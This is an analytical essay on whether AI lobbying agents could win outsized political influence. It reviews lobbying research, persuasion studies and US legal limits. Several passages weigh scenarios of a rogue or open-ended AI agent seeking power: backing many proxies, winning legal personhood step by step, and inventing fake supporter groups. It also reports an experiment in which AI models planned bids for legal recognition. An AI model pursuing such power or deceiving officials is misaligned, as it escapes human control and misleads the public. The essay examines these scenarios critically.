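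More detailed laws give lobbyists more places to insert favours. *AI-Generated Law* (2025) suggests that AI could draft separate rules for thousands of special cases, letting the people who direct it set their preferred policy in each one, perhaps without others noticing. McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that legislators and agencies are increasingly using AI for drafting.

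There is some evidence that AI can find weak points in legal text. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "laws"*, a collection of his blog posts, quotes a group that used language models to find a substantial number of vulnerabilities in German law that, to the group's knowledge, nobody had recorded before. Old flaws can do real damage, as in Australia, where a ban on dual citizens in parliament, in force since 1901, caused a political crisis in 2017 (*Legal Zero-Days*, 2025). But the group Schneier quotes also notes that courts neutralize most such exploits through interpretation. Finding a gap in an existing law is also a different skill from getting a new provision passed.

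Schneier and Sanders have also become more hopeful about some uses of AI. *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* (2025), a review of their book *Rewiring Democracy*, calls them admitted AI optimists. *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025), an extract from the book, describes an AI that learns a citizen's political views and acts on that person's behalf. If many people had such a proxy, groups that could never afford a lobbyist might get something like one.

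Their main fear now seems to be the people and companies that control AI, rather than the agents. In an interview with Jacobsen (2025), in *Rewiring Democracy*, they say that the concentration of wealth and power is a bigger problem than AI, but that AI makes it worse. An essay they published after the 2026 elections says that AI companies and their supporters spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the campaigns. It also lists four newly elected Democratic senators who ran against giveaways to technology billionaires, so the spending did not keep all such candidates out of office.

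### Why a small advantage might be enough

Other believers focus more on persuasion than on drafting. The more careful among them expect persuasion tools to improve gradually, and defences to improve too. They don't assume the machine of popular imagination that can talk anyone into anything. They think even a modest advantage could matter a great deal, because someone who makes many requests benefits from it many times.

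The bill in the earlier example has a 70% chance of passing each of six stages, and so about a 12% chance overall. If an agent made success 30% more likely at every stage, each chance would rise from 70% to 91%, and the overall chance would rise to 0.91⁶, or about 57%. If the improvement at each stage were only 5%, the overall chance would be about 16%. Nobody has measured how large the improvement would be with real legislators, and the forecast depends almost entirely on it.

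The main reason to expect AI to become more persuasive than people is that it could get more practice. Some approaches work only on certain kinds of people and take a lot of trial and error to get right. No human has had enough conversations to work these out systematically, but a system with millions of users might. It would also learn quickly which approaches failed, while a human campaign may not find out until an election.

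Such a system could influence people without talking to them, by testing messages on different audiences, selecting what people read, or coaching a human during a conversation. Coaching is probably the most useful of these for lobbying, because a former congressional aide can get the meeting and the AI can suggest what to say in it. The aide could still get only a limited number of meetings, but each might achieve more.

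The argument that AI lobbyists would improve through practice is much stronger for persuading voters than for persuading legislators. Congress has only 535 voting members, and a committee chair would not agree to a thousand trial conversations. An agent could practise on state legislators or simulated ones, but it would not know how well the lessons applied to the member of Congress it was trying to persuade.

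Believers also point out that some humans have gained enormous power through political skill. An AI that was only slightly more skilled could back many proxies at once, such as candidates, local associations or think-tank writers, and put more effort into those that made progress. If each of 50 proxies independently had a 2% chance of becoming influential, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 64%. The AI could also wait years for a crisis that made its preferred policy look reasonable.

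Rich donors already back many campaigns at once, so the method is not new, and cheap AI labour would not cover the cost of 50 campaigns. The usual historical examples, such as Lenin and Napoleon, came to power through revolutions and coups, so they are weak evidence of what someone can achieve through meetings and amendments.

A rogue agent might use small legal gains to make larger ones possible. *AI, Strategic Misalignment, and Paths to Legal Autonomy*, a speculative essay, describes an AI system that wins one minor legal recognition after another until the law treats it as a person. It could then own property, hire lobbyists and donate to campaigns. The essay also reports an experiment in which three AI models were asked how they would seek greater legal recognition. All three aimed for full legal personhood. When they criticised one another's plans, they agreed that this was too ambitious,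 and they eventually drafted a court petition.

The models were doing what a person had asked, so this shows that they could prepare the paperwork but is little evidence of whether they would want to. The essay also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorems that the law must contain some route to AI rights. That does not follow, because the theorems concern formal mathematical systems, and a judge who dislikes an argument's conclusion can reject it.

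### The believers' argument in full

Some of these writers fear the agents and others fear the agents' owners, but their arguments fit together. Each step below is followed by the part of the discussion that tests it.

1. AI makes the labour of lobbying almost free, so a side can do far more of it than any human lobby could afford. (*Whether more lobbying effort and money buy more policy*)
2. AI can tailor its messages and tactics to each target, and can do so at least slightly better than skilled people. (*Whether machine-written letters and comments move officials*, and *Whether AI persuasion of voters can change law*)
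3. Copies of an agent can share what they learn, act together in many places, and keep going for years, so they can outlast opponents and build support before anyone resists. (*How allies and public attention limit a well-funded lobby*)
4. The existing data describe only human lobbyists, who had none of these advantages and could not work through AI systems that advise officials. (*Influence through AI that advises officials and drafts law*)
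5. AI lobbyists could therefore win far more often than the human record suggests. (*How large the influence could be in numbers*)

Sceptics can accept that labour will become cheap and still reject the conclusion, because they think the main limit on lobbying is officials' attention. One essay on Schneier's blog comes close to this view, arguing that free-speech law assumes speech is costly and attention plentiful, and that a system producing millions of tailored political messages an hour reverses both assumptions. If attention is that scarce, each extra message is worth less.

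The record of human lobbying is the sceptics' best evidence for a low estimate. If it is a poor guide to AI lobbying, they lose that evidence, but this doesn't support a high estimate. AI lobbyists could even do worse than humans, for example if offices stopped trusting anything a machine might have written.

Tailoring messages to each office also risks exposure. In *PoliticalSim*, simulated interest groups told legislators how a bill would affect their districts. Groups that stood to gain reported the benefits accurately or overstated them, while groups that stood to lose reported them accurately or understated them. Real offices compare notes and can keep what lobbyists send them, so an agent that told 50 offices 50 different stories would leave a written record of it.

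### Whether anyone can be that persuasive

The most direct objection is that extraordinary persuasion may not exist. Famous politicians usually rise to power once or twice, in circumstances that suit them, and it is hard to name anyone who has done it repeatedly in very different political systems. This suggests that luck and timing explain much of what looks like genius. Salespeople train to persuade, but beyond a fairly low level of skill, their success seems to depend mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts.

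Sceptics add that greater skill helps more in some activities than in others. Nobody can be superhuman at noughts and crosses, because an ordinary adult can play it perfectly. Chess has clear rules and quick feedback, so the best players can be far better than everyone else. Politics is noisy, and people resist when they notice someone manipulating them. Even the best political forecasters beat others only over fairly short periods. If persuasion is more like political forecasting than chess, a far more intelligent agent might be only a little more successful.

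Believers have a good reply to the point about sales. If success depends on finding the right audience and trying many times, AI can do both cheaply. They also cite Lyndon Johnson as an example of how political talent can produce repeated success. Johnson dominated the Senate as majority leader in the 1950s, and as president he got the Civil Rights Act of 1964 through it. People also don't always resist pressure, and sometimes they join a cause because others have, much as officials in Washington prefer to join a side that prominent officials already support.

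AI systems are already more persuasive than human experts in text conversations, as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462* from experiments with 6,923 people. This counts against the evolutionary version of the objection, which holds that AI should surpass humans at persuasion much later than at advanced mathematics, because humans evolved to persuade one another and hardly at all to do advanced mathematics. Human ability therefore does not seem to be the limit. It is still unclear how far AI can exceed it, and whether the advantage extends to persuading a legislator who has staff, a party and a public voting record to defend.

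Part of the disagreement is about what counts as persuasion. *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, concludes that the most effective method is to bribe or blackmail people and convince them that you will follow through. By that definition, superhuman persuasion looks quite achievable, but bribery and blackmail are crimes rather than lobbying. Lyndon Johnson's success also depended on more than talk, since a majority leader can offer good committee seats and a president can offer much more. An AI lobbying agent could offer only what its principal had, such as donations, votes or a factory in the right district, and cheaper labour does not make those less scarce.

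## Whether more lobbying effort and money buy more policy

The argument that AI lobbying agents could acquire a lot of political influence assumes that a side able to do far more lobbying will win more often. Some studies find that companies earn back many times what they spend on lobbying. These studies support the assumption less than they seem to, because a company can earn a very high return from lobbying that barely changes what Congress does.

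### The 22,000% return

In the early 2000s, American multinationals held large profits abroad. They would owe US tax of up to 35% if they brought the money home, so many left it there. The American Jobs Creation Act, passed in October 2004, gave them one year to bring it back at a tax rate of 5.25%.

*Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) uses audited tax disclosures to compare what companies saved through a tax provision with what they had spent lobbying for it. Each dollar of lobbying was associated with more than $220 of tax savings, a return of 22,000%. Together, 93 large firms spent $283 million and saved more than $62 billion, according to a news report quoted in Tax Research UK's *22,000%* (2009). The drugmaker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?*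 (2009).

This calculation attributes the whole saving to lobbying, as if the tax holiday had no chance without it. But the campaign would have been worthwhile in expectation even if it had raised the provision's chance of passing by only half a percentage point, because half of one percent of $62 billion is $310 million, which is more than the campaign cost.

The estimated saving is probably also too high, since a company that left its profits abroad would have paid no US tax on them that year. The researchers also chose a provision that had passed. The same method applied to the campaign in Congress against the telephone tax would give a return of minus 100%. Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody knows whether such a high return is normal, because the direct benefit of lobbying is usually impossible to estimate. Some companies probably lose money on lobbying, as WFIT (2012),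 a Florida radio station, noted.

Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons (2009), in *Lobbying and Taxes*, studied all US firms with publicly available financial statements, so they did not select firms because their lobbying had succeeded. They compared each firm's lobbying spending in one year with its effective tax rate in the next. For the average firm that lobbies, spending 1% more on lobbying was associated with a tax rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower.

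That relationship cannot hold for large increases in lobbying, because even at the lower figure, doubling its lobbying would cut a firm's tax rate by at least 35 points, the entire federal corporate rate at the time. Firms may also lobby more when they are planning investments that would reduce their tax anyway. The abstract of *Lobbying and Taxes* reports that the cost to the government appears modest, so these firms were probably winning narrow provisions rather than changing tax policy as a whole. An AI agent that reads every tax bill could plausibly help a client find more such provisions.

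### How a tiny effect can pay well

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, also counted the policies that failed. Kang collected the 538 energy policies that members of Congress proposed in 2007 and 2008, leaving out the annual spending bills. A policy here is the part of a bill that deals with one issue. Kang compared the wording of different bills to follow a policy from one to another. A tax credit for solar energy, for example, failed as part of an energy bill and then became law as part of the 2008 bank bailout. Only 45 of the 538 policies became law, and 387 never reached the floor of either chamber.

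Lobbying reports give an organisation's total spending but not how much went on each policy. Kang therefore built a mathematical model in which four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) each decide how much to spend on each policy, given what the others are likely to spend. Kang assumed that a coalition keeps spending until an extra dollar would bring only a dollar in expected benefit. Kang could then use data on which policies each coalition lobbied on, and which ones passed, to estimate what the policies were worth to it and what effect its spending had.

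On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by 0.05 percentage points. The largest effect on any policy was 0.4 points. Yet the average return was 137% to 152%, because the policies were worth so much. The coal coalition, for instance, spent about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on, and the average policy was worth $802 million to it. A rise of 0.05 points in the chance of getting $802 million is worth about $400,000.

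The estimated return depends on the assumption that lobbies spend sensibly. If a coalition wasted its money, the model would produce a high estimate of how much it valued the policy. The estimates of how spending changes a policy's chances are more useful for forecasting AI's influence. They apply to a coalition with no rivals, in the conditions where its money has the most effect.

| Spending on one policy | Rise in its chance if the coalition supports it | Fall in its chance if the coalition opposes it |
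|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.005 points | 0.12 points |
| $66,000 | 0.017 points | 0.40 points |
| $3,000,000 | 0.050 points | 1.19 points |

Money spent opposing a policy had over twenty times the effect of money spent supporting it, which fits the status quo advantage. But this gap is uncertain, because the estimated effect of $3 million of opposition is compatible with no effect, and Kang found that the gap may disappear in a model with a different formula.

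The table also shows steeply diminishing returns. Spending 3,000 times as much had only ten times the effect, so each tenfold increase roughly doubled it. If AI made all lobbying ten times cheaper, a lobby with the same budget could do ten times as much and have about twice the effect. Doing even more would then be profitable. Under Kang's formula, the lobby would do about 25 times as much as before and have about 2.5 times the effect, which would raise an average effect of 0.05 points to roughly 0.13.

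This is a long extrapolation from one industry in one Congress, although Kang's model also explains the next two Congresses reasonably well. It leaves out lobbying that gets an idea introduced or keeps it out of Congress. Kang (2015) warns in a shorter account, *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, that the results do not mean policy would stay the same if lobbying were banned.

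Other estimates are much larger, such as the rise from 17% to 32% for well-resourced challengers in the 98-issue study. That study counted all of a side's resources, including its members and connections, and looked only at issues that lobbyists were already working on. Kang measured only spending, and included hundreds of proposals that Congress hardly considered.

Lobbying may also matter more on a major bill whose outcome is uncertain. On the 2009 climate bill, lobbying by firms that expected to lose money was significantly more effective than lobbying by firms that expected to gain, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode, the economists who did the study, estimated that lobbying reduced the bill's chances by about 13 percentage points. So the effect could be a small fraction of a percentage point on a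 typical provision and more than ten points on a closely balanced bill. An AI agent would do best to concentrate on closely balanced bills, but those also attract the most opponents.

### Why companies do not spend more

If political spending really returned 22,000%, companies should spend more on it until the return fell to an ordinary level. The economist Gordon Tullock asked in 1972 why they do not. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder took up the question in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2002) by studying campaign donations.

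Political donations are small next to what is at stake. Candidates, parties and other organisations raised about $3 billion for the 2000 national elections, and the federal government spent $2 trillion that year. One earlier estimate implied that $192,000 of donations from sugar producers in 1985 had saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. If donations brought returns like that, every industry should have been donating as much as it could, but 40% of Fortune 500 companies had no political action committee (PAC), a fund through which a company's managers can donate together. Only 4% of PAC donations to congressional candidates were close to the legal limit of $10,000.

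Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that donations buy little. They reviewed nearly 40 articles on whether PAC money changes legislators' votes, and in three out of four estimates the money had no significant effect or seemed to reduce support. They also tested this using the US Chamber of Commerce's ratings of House members from 1978 to 1994. With the usual method, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs moved a member's rating by at most two points out of 100, while replacing a member with one from the other party moved it by more than 30. When they compared each member only with that same member in other years, the effect of donations disappeared.

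In their view, most people donate to politics for much the same reasons they give to charity. A group of 94 top executives, who presumably had a lot to gain from favorable laws, gave about 0.05% of their annual pay to politics.

This evidence covers donations and recorded votes, so it doesn't show that lobbying fails. Money could also matter earlier and less visibly, as Amy McKay found with the health-care amendments that a Senate committee considered in 2009. Diminishing returns to lobbying are another possible answer to Tullock's question. The first lobbyist a company hires may be extremely valuable and the fortieth nearly useless, so the average return can be high even when there is no reason to spend more. If so, an AI agent will help a client with no lobbyists far more than one that already has forty.

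### Whose preferences become policy

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) is the best-known evidence that organised interests get their way. It uses 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about whether people favoured a proposed change in federal policy. For each question, Gilens and Page estimated the views of Americans with average incomes and of those at the 90th percentile, and recorded which side the most powerful interest groups took and whether the change happened within four years.

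With the views of the affluent and of interest groups held constant, the chance of a policy change was about 30% whether few or many average citizens supported it. The chance was 18% when one in five affluent people supported the change and 45% when four in five did. It was 16% when interest groups strongly opposed the change and 47% when they strongly favoured it.

Bashir (2015) showed that the result for average citizens is unreliable. Rich and average Americans mostly want the same things, and the correlation between their views is 0.78 even after Gilens and Page's corrections. When two variables are this similar, a regression can easily attribute the influence of one to the other. In simulations where average citizens had about half as much influence as the affluent, Gilens and Page's method still estimated almost none in more than 20% of trials. When the two groups disagreed, average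 citizens got their way about as often as the affluent did.

The finding on interest groups is less exposed to this criticism, because the groups' positions were almost unrelated to the views of either income group. But it concerns which side powerful groups were on, and provides little information about how hard they lobbied. Some of them may have backed changes that officials already wanted. Gilens and Page also built diminishing returns into their measure, so a second group on a side counted for more than an eleventh group did. All three influences together explained only 7.4% of the variation in outcomes. An AI agent might have a large effect if it persuaded several major groups to change sides, but the finding is little evidence that sending more letters for groups already on its side would do the same.

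Lee Drutman and co-authors, writing for the Sunlight Foundation, trace the interest groups' success to a small set of constant lobbyists. More than 10,000 organisations pay for lobbying each year, and most get in one another's way, so their spending tends to cancel out. Gilens and Page mostly studied the few that can afford to be present everywhere and look strong enough to discourage opponents, while the 98-issue study covered a wider sample.

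A later version of that research, *The Interest Group Top Tier* (2019), covers all 37,706 organisations that reported lobbying between 1998 and 2012. The top 100 accounted for about a third of the spending and a third of the lobbyists. In 2009 a business had to spend at least $4.93 million on lobbying to be among the top 100 businesses, about twice as much as in 1998 after adjusting for inflation.

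AI could greatly reduce the cost of part of this constant presence. A small association could follow every committee and keep a current brief for every office, which used to take dozens of staff. But if thousands of associations do this, more of them will compete for the same offices' attention, and an organisation will need something else to stand out.

A group's age may be part of that something else. *What it takes to be a major player in policymaking* (Grossmann, 2014) found that the best predictors of a group's prominence were how long it had been in Washington and how many lobbyists it had on its own staff. Donations and hired lobbying firms were weaker predictors. Policy historians credited nearly 300 groups with at least one policy change since 1945, but fewer than 10% of those groups with three or more. AI agents can do some of the work of in-house staff, but a new group that uses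 them would still lack an older group's decades of dealings with committees.

### What lobbyists are paid for

The prices clients pay suggest which parts of lobbying are scarce. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, studied lobbyists who had worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24%. The lobbyist still knew as much about policy, so the drop measures what clients had been paying for the connection. The drop was immediate and long-lasting, and it was larger for more senior senators.

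Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi reached a similar conclusion in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, which examined whether lobbyists stay with a subject or with a politician. Bombardini explains in UBC News' *Connections trump expertise for U.S. federal lobbyists, study suggests* (2011) that if a health lobbyist is connected to a member of the health committee who moves to the finance committee, the lobbyist is likely to start working on finance. They also found that politicians of both parties listen to some experts, so clients pay for expertise too, but they paid extra for connections more consistently.

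Fees reflect what clients value, which may differ from what changes policy. Still, the lobbyists in the senator study kept about three-quarters of their revenue, so clients were paying for a good deal besides that one relationship. AI could compete for some of that other work. The remaining work might then become more expensive, because clients with unlimited drafts would want more meetings to present them. Former aides who can arrange those meetings would charge higher fees, taking part of what clients had saved.

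Donations also seem to help with access. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. The requests were randomly assigned to describe the attendees as either local campaign donors or local constituents. Senior policymakers were available three to four times as often when the attendees were described as donors. Other experiments have not found this preference, so its true size is uncertain. The experiment also did not measure what resulted from the meetings.

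Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff's *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) offers a theory that is more encouraging for AI lobbyists. It argues that lobbyists supply free labour rather than change minds, which would explain why they spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. A legislator has too few staff and must divide a fixed amount of effort among many goals. When a lobbyist provides research, draft text and vote counts, progress on one goal takes less effort, so the legislator does more about it without having changed any opinion. Legislators who oppose that goal have no use for this help, so lobbying them achieves little.

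If this theory is right, AI agents can mass-produce the help that makes lobbying work. An agent could give a sympathetic but overstretched state legislator something close to a full policy staff. The advantage may not last, because once the legislator's own office has a good AI model, free research from a lobbyist saves it little work. The legislator would no longer be short of staff time but would still need committee time and colleagues' votes.

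Adam Zelizer tested whether information by itself affects legislators, using field experiments in which randomly chosen members of a state legislature received briefings on pending bills. The briefings made them more likely to co-sponsor the bills, and some of the effect seemed to spread to colleagues who shared their offices. This is some of the best evidence that a useful briefing can matter. But co-sponsoring a bill is a much smaller step than passing it, and state legislators usually have fewer staff than members of Congress, so they probably learn more from a briefing. The effect would presumably also shrink if every legislator received a hundred briefings a week.

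| What a lobby needs | What AI does to its cost |
|---|---|
| Monitoring bills, research, drafting | Cuts it to almost nothing |
| Working out whom to approach and when | Cuts it a lot, though the advice may be wrong |
| Trust built up over years | Changes it little |
| A meeting with a senior official | May raise it, as more people ask |
| Donations, votes, jobs in a district | Leaves it about the same |

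The division matters because the other inputs limit how much cheap labour helps. Suppose a lobby spends half its budget on research and drafting and half on access. If research and drafting become free, it can spend twice as much on access. Under the diminishing returns in Kang's estimates, that would raise its effect by about 22%, far less than the 2.5-fold increase if everything became ten times cheaper. Nobody knows the real split, but the experience of former Senate aides suggests that access makes up a substantial part.

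### What an AI cannot do in its own name

An AI system cannot register as a federal lobbyist. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a lobbyist as an individual who is paid by a client for services that include more than one contact with officials, and who spends at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying. In federal statutes "individual" ordinarily means a human being, and a federal appeals court read the word that way in 2022 when it ruled that an AI system could not be the inventor on a patent. The client must also be a person or an organisation. But the Act does not stop a company from using software to write and send its messages to congressional aides.

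An organisation that lobbies for itself has to register only if at least one of its employees is a lobbyist, so a company whose AI agent made all its contacts with officials might claim that it employs no lobbyists. The claim would be doubtful, because the employee who set the agent to work has arguably made those contacts. If the claim succeeded, large AI campaigns would be missing from the public reports that most lobbying research depends on.

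Donations are harder for an AI to make. A corporation cannot give its own money directly to a federal candidate, and a PAC has to raise voluntary donations from individuals. As Ansolabehere and colleagues point out, people are the ultimate source of all PAC contributions. An agent that gave people money to donate under their own names would break the ban on contributions in the name of another. A company can spend unlimited amounts on its own political advertising if it does not coordinate with a candidate. An agent could plan that advertising, but the company would supply the money and bear the legal responsibility.

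Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have also ruled out legal personhood for AI. Utah's law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise it. These laws block one route to legal autonomy in those states, but they don't bind Congress or other states, and companies there can still use AI lobbying agents. There may also be a way round them. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that software could control a limited liability company with no human members. Such a company could sign contracts and hire lobbyists if courts accepted the arrangement.

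These rules are a minor inconvenience for a client agent, since the client signs the forms and pays the bills. An open-ended agent needs a principal who will do the same without checking closely. The rules further handicap a rogue agent, because each person who signs a report, hosts a meeting or makes a donation for it might notice what it is doing.

### When both sides have agents

Suppose two sides are equally strong, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to the weight of its lobbying. If agents double one side's weight, its chance rises from 50% to 67%. Once the other side gets similar agents, both return to 50% but spend more. The example probably overstates even the temporary gain, because it assumes that lobbying alone decides the issue. Kang suggests that lobbying may already be close to this kind of zero-sum game, in which both sides' spending hardly affects policy.

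Lobbying effects cancel out only when there is an opponent. In Kang's data, coalitions lobbied on 460 policies, but on both sides of only 167. On those 167, about 20% of the effects cancelled out. There was probably more opposition than this, because the model leaves out environmental groups. Even so, many provisions seem to attract interest from only one side of an industry, and AI lobbying for that side would have no rival AI to offset it.

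Agents could bring new opponents into these cases. A consumer group that cannot afford to pay someone to read energy bills could have an agent read all of them and object to the worst. Diminishing returns would help such a group. In Kang's estimates, the first $1,000 of lobbying on a policy has a tenth of the effect of $3 million, so the gap in influence between rich and poor groups could narrow even if rich groups bought much better agents. However, these effects are very small, and a poor group would still lack donors and former Senate aides.

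If both challengers and defenders have agents, defenders may gain more, because raising doubts is often enough for them to win. Kang's estimates also suggest this, though the gap between supporting and opposing a policy depends on the model used. Widespread access to AI lobbying agents could therefore reduce the number of proposals that pass, whoever makes them.

If one side has capable agents two years before its opponents, it could upset this balance for a while. Large companies can already afford lobbyists, so a new industry, or a wealthy individual with strong views and no Washington office, may gain the most from having agents early.

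## How allies and public attention limit a well-funded lobby

A new industry with capable agents and plenty of money could still lose if it had too few allies or drew too much public attention. Studies of human lobbying suggest that both matter, though their findings differ on how much. The AI industry's campaigns of 2025 and 2026 are a useful test because the industry was very rich and its requests became very public.

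### What coalitions add

Early studies found that lobbies working in coalitions won no more often than those working alone, and sometimes less often. This may be because groups look for partners mainly when they expect a hard fight. Later researchers got clearer results by asking who was on each side and what they contributed.

Klüver (2012), in *Die Macht der Informationen*, studied 2,696 interest groups that commented on 56 planned European laws. The European Commission publishes an early draft, invites comments, and then makes a formal proposal to the Council and Parliament. Klüver used software that estimates a document's position from how often particular words appear in it, and counted a group as successful if the proposal moved from the draft towards the group's position. She treated all the groups on the same side of the draft as one coalition, even if they had never spoken to each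 other.

Klüver counted the words in each side's comments to measure how much information it supplied. A side that supplied half the words on an issue, rather than a quarter, was about 13 percentage points more likely to succeed while the Commission was writing its proposal, and about 10 points more likely once the Council and Parliament were deciding. The length of a group's own comment had no detectable effect beyond what it added to the side's total.

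This finding may overstate how much influence AI agents could gain by writing more. Klüver used length as a rough measure of useful information, which was reasonable when a long submission took experts weeks to write. An agent could triple a side's output in an afternoon, enough to raise its share of the words from a quarter to half if its opponents wrote nothing more. But once anyone can generate 400 pages, length will be a poor guide to what a side knows. The Commission also relied on outsiders because it was short of staff (it employed far fewer people than the city of Rotterdam), and its officials can now use AI for some of that work.

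The estimates are also less certain than a sample of 2,696 suggests, because all the groups on a side win or lose together, which leaves only 56 outcomes. In Klüver's list of those outcomes, the side with more groups won 35 of the 54 debates where the sides differed in size. In the later stage, it won 24 of 40, which could easily be chance. *The contextual nature of lobbying* (Klüver 2011), an earlier article using the same data, found that success depended on the relative size of the coalitions and the salience of the issue, and that the characteristics of individual groups made no systematic difference.

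American agencies also seem to respond to coalitions, though the mix of members matters. In 2012, David Nelson and Susan Webb Yackee found that coalitions influenced federal rules when their members agreed on what they wanted and some of them could supply technical information. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar 2021) examined jointly signed comments on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions that combined different kinds of organisation, but not from bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions.

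*When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) compared 122 coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Coalitions that brought together different interests, such as businesses and charities, did better than uniform ones on issues that many advocates were working on, but worse on issues that drew few advocates. Junk's explanation is that politicians worry more about a backlash when many advocates are involved, so they value signs of broad support, and coalition partners have more reason to overcome their differences.

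Dwidar found nearly the opposite, with diverse coalitions doing especially well on American rules that attracted little attention. This may be because an agency has to consider the comments it receives on a rule even if hardly anyone else cares about it. An AI agent would therefore have to judge case by case whether allies were worth having.

### Whether an agent could recruit allies

An agent could do much of the work of building a coalition. It could read the newsletters and past comments of several thousand organisations, work out which would gain from a proposal, and write to each of those about its own reasons to support the proposal. It could then revise a joint letter until everyone accepted the wording. Junk names the cost of cooperation as one of the main obstacles to diverse coalitions, so cheaper labour should make such coalitions more common.

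The other obstacle Junk mentions is the risk to each partner's reputation, which AI reduces much less. A patients' charity that signs a drug company's letter may lose donors, so it will probably want something in return, such as a change to the proposal, and only the drug company can agree to that. A client agent would have to keep asking its principal for permission, while an open-ended agent could make compromises on its own.

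Officials treat a broad coalition as evidence of support partly because it is hard to put together. If AI agents could collect a hundred signatures over a weekend, officials would probably start asking what the signatories had done besides sign. The most valuable allies would then be those willing to do something difficult or risky, such as sending their members to a hearing or criticising a politician they usually support.

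Inventing groups would be quicker than recruiting them, but an invented group is a poor substitute. In a later book, *Lobbying in the European Union*, Klüver argues that interest groups offer policymakers information, citizen support and economic power, according to a review by Voltolini (2013). An invented group can supply information, but it has no members who vote and no factory that might close. Voltolini suggests that citizen support and economic power may also be kinds of information, because policymakers mostly learn about them from the groups. If so, a false claim of support might work until somebody checked it.

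Lobbyists have faked public support without AI. In 2009 a lobbying firm sent members of Congress about a dozen forged letters against that year's climate bill on behalf of a coal industry coalition. Some of the letters were in the names of real local charities. A House committee investigated, and the firm and its clients were publicly embarrassed. But the members who received the letters didn't learn of the forgery until after they had voted.

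An invented group might therefore go undetected for the few weeks it takes to pass a quiet amendment. It would be much less likely to go undetected through a long campaign, because an aide might ask to meet its local members, and opponents could use their own agents to check every name on a letter. Exposure would also drive away the real allies. A principal with a reputation to protect would probably do better to openly fund a small but real group.

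### Quiet politics

How much a lobby needs allies depends partly on how much attention the public is paying. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper developed the theory of "quiet politics" in a 2011 book about business and government. Culpepper (2012) writes in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

The theory starts from the premise that voters can follow only a few issues, and that governments respond to voters mainly when they think voters are paying attention. Politicians often leave the other issues to officials and expert committees, many of whose members come from the companies concerned. Expertise is a great advantage there. When the press takes up an issue, politicians need a position they can defend in public, and expertise counts for less.

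The 98-issue study found almost no correlation between salience and policy change. This doesn't contradict Culpepper's theory, which is about who gets their way rather than whether policy changes.

Business can still win a dispute that attracts wide public attention. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes a Swiss referendum on an inheritance tax. United business associations presented the tax as a threat to small and medium-sized companies and helped to turn voters against it. But Swiss business lost other popular votes, on immigration and executive pay. Companies are also weaker when they disagree with one another, as British firms did over leaving the European Union. Other interests benefit from quiet politics too, including Danish trade unions, which use the same methods as business.

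Culpepper thinks quiet politics has survived the rise of populist parties, but that these parties threaten the respect for experts it depends on. This could be a particular problem for AI lobbyists, because politicians could presumably win more votes by dismissing a machine's advice than by dismissing a banker's.

### When European business loses

The most detailed European evidence comes from Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, who studied 70 proposals that the Commission made between 2008 and 2010. They interviewed the officials responsible, who identified 112 disputed issues and placed 1,043 lobbying organisations on a scale from 0 to 100 for each issue. The officials also gave the position of the final law and of the "reversion point", meaning the policy that would apply if no law passed. The researchers then calculated each organisation's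 success:

Success = |preferred policy − reversion point| − |preferred policy − outcome|

The score is positive if the law moved policy closer to what the organisation wanted. One issue was how much noise car tyres could make. The manufacturers wanted no new limits, so their position and the reversion point were both 0, and environmental groups were at 100. The final limits were at about 75, so the manufacturers scored −75 and the environmental groups scored +75.

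Overall, 65% of citizen groups gained from the final law, compared with 39% of business lobbies. Only 12% of citizen groups lost ground, compared with 44% of business lobbies. The average scores depended a good deal on the setting:

| Setting | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| Little conflict between interest groups | +9.6 | +15.8 |
| Much conflict between interest groups | −8.7 | +28.1 |
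| Parliament shares the decision | −2.6 | +30.8 |
| Other procedures, where Parliament is mostly just consulted | +23.6 | +14.1 |

Business did best where it had few opponents and an elected parliament had little say, which broadly fits the theory of quiet politics. But media attention made no difference to its success. This may be partly because Dür and colleagues left out nearly all the proposals that newspapers had ignored. Still, the result suggests organised opposition may matter more than press coverage in itself.

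Part of the gap between business and citizen groups comes from what each wanted. The Commission mostly proposes new regulation, which citizen groups tend to favour and companies tend to oppose. A company that wants no law at all can score no higher than zero, and 36% of the business lobbies wanted this. The main findings held when the researchers excluded organisations that wanted no law.

These companies were defending existing policy, which is usually the stronger position in Washington. Defending existing policy is much harder in Brussels once the Commission has made a proposal, because the Commission avoids proposing laws it expects to fail. Of the 125 proposals it introduced in 2008 under the ordinary procedure, 108 had been completed by the time of the study and eight had lapsed or been withdrawn. An AI agent opposing European regulation would need to act before the proposal appeared,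 a stage this study does not cover.

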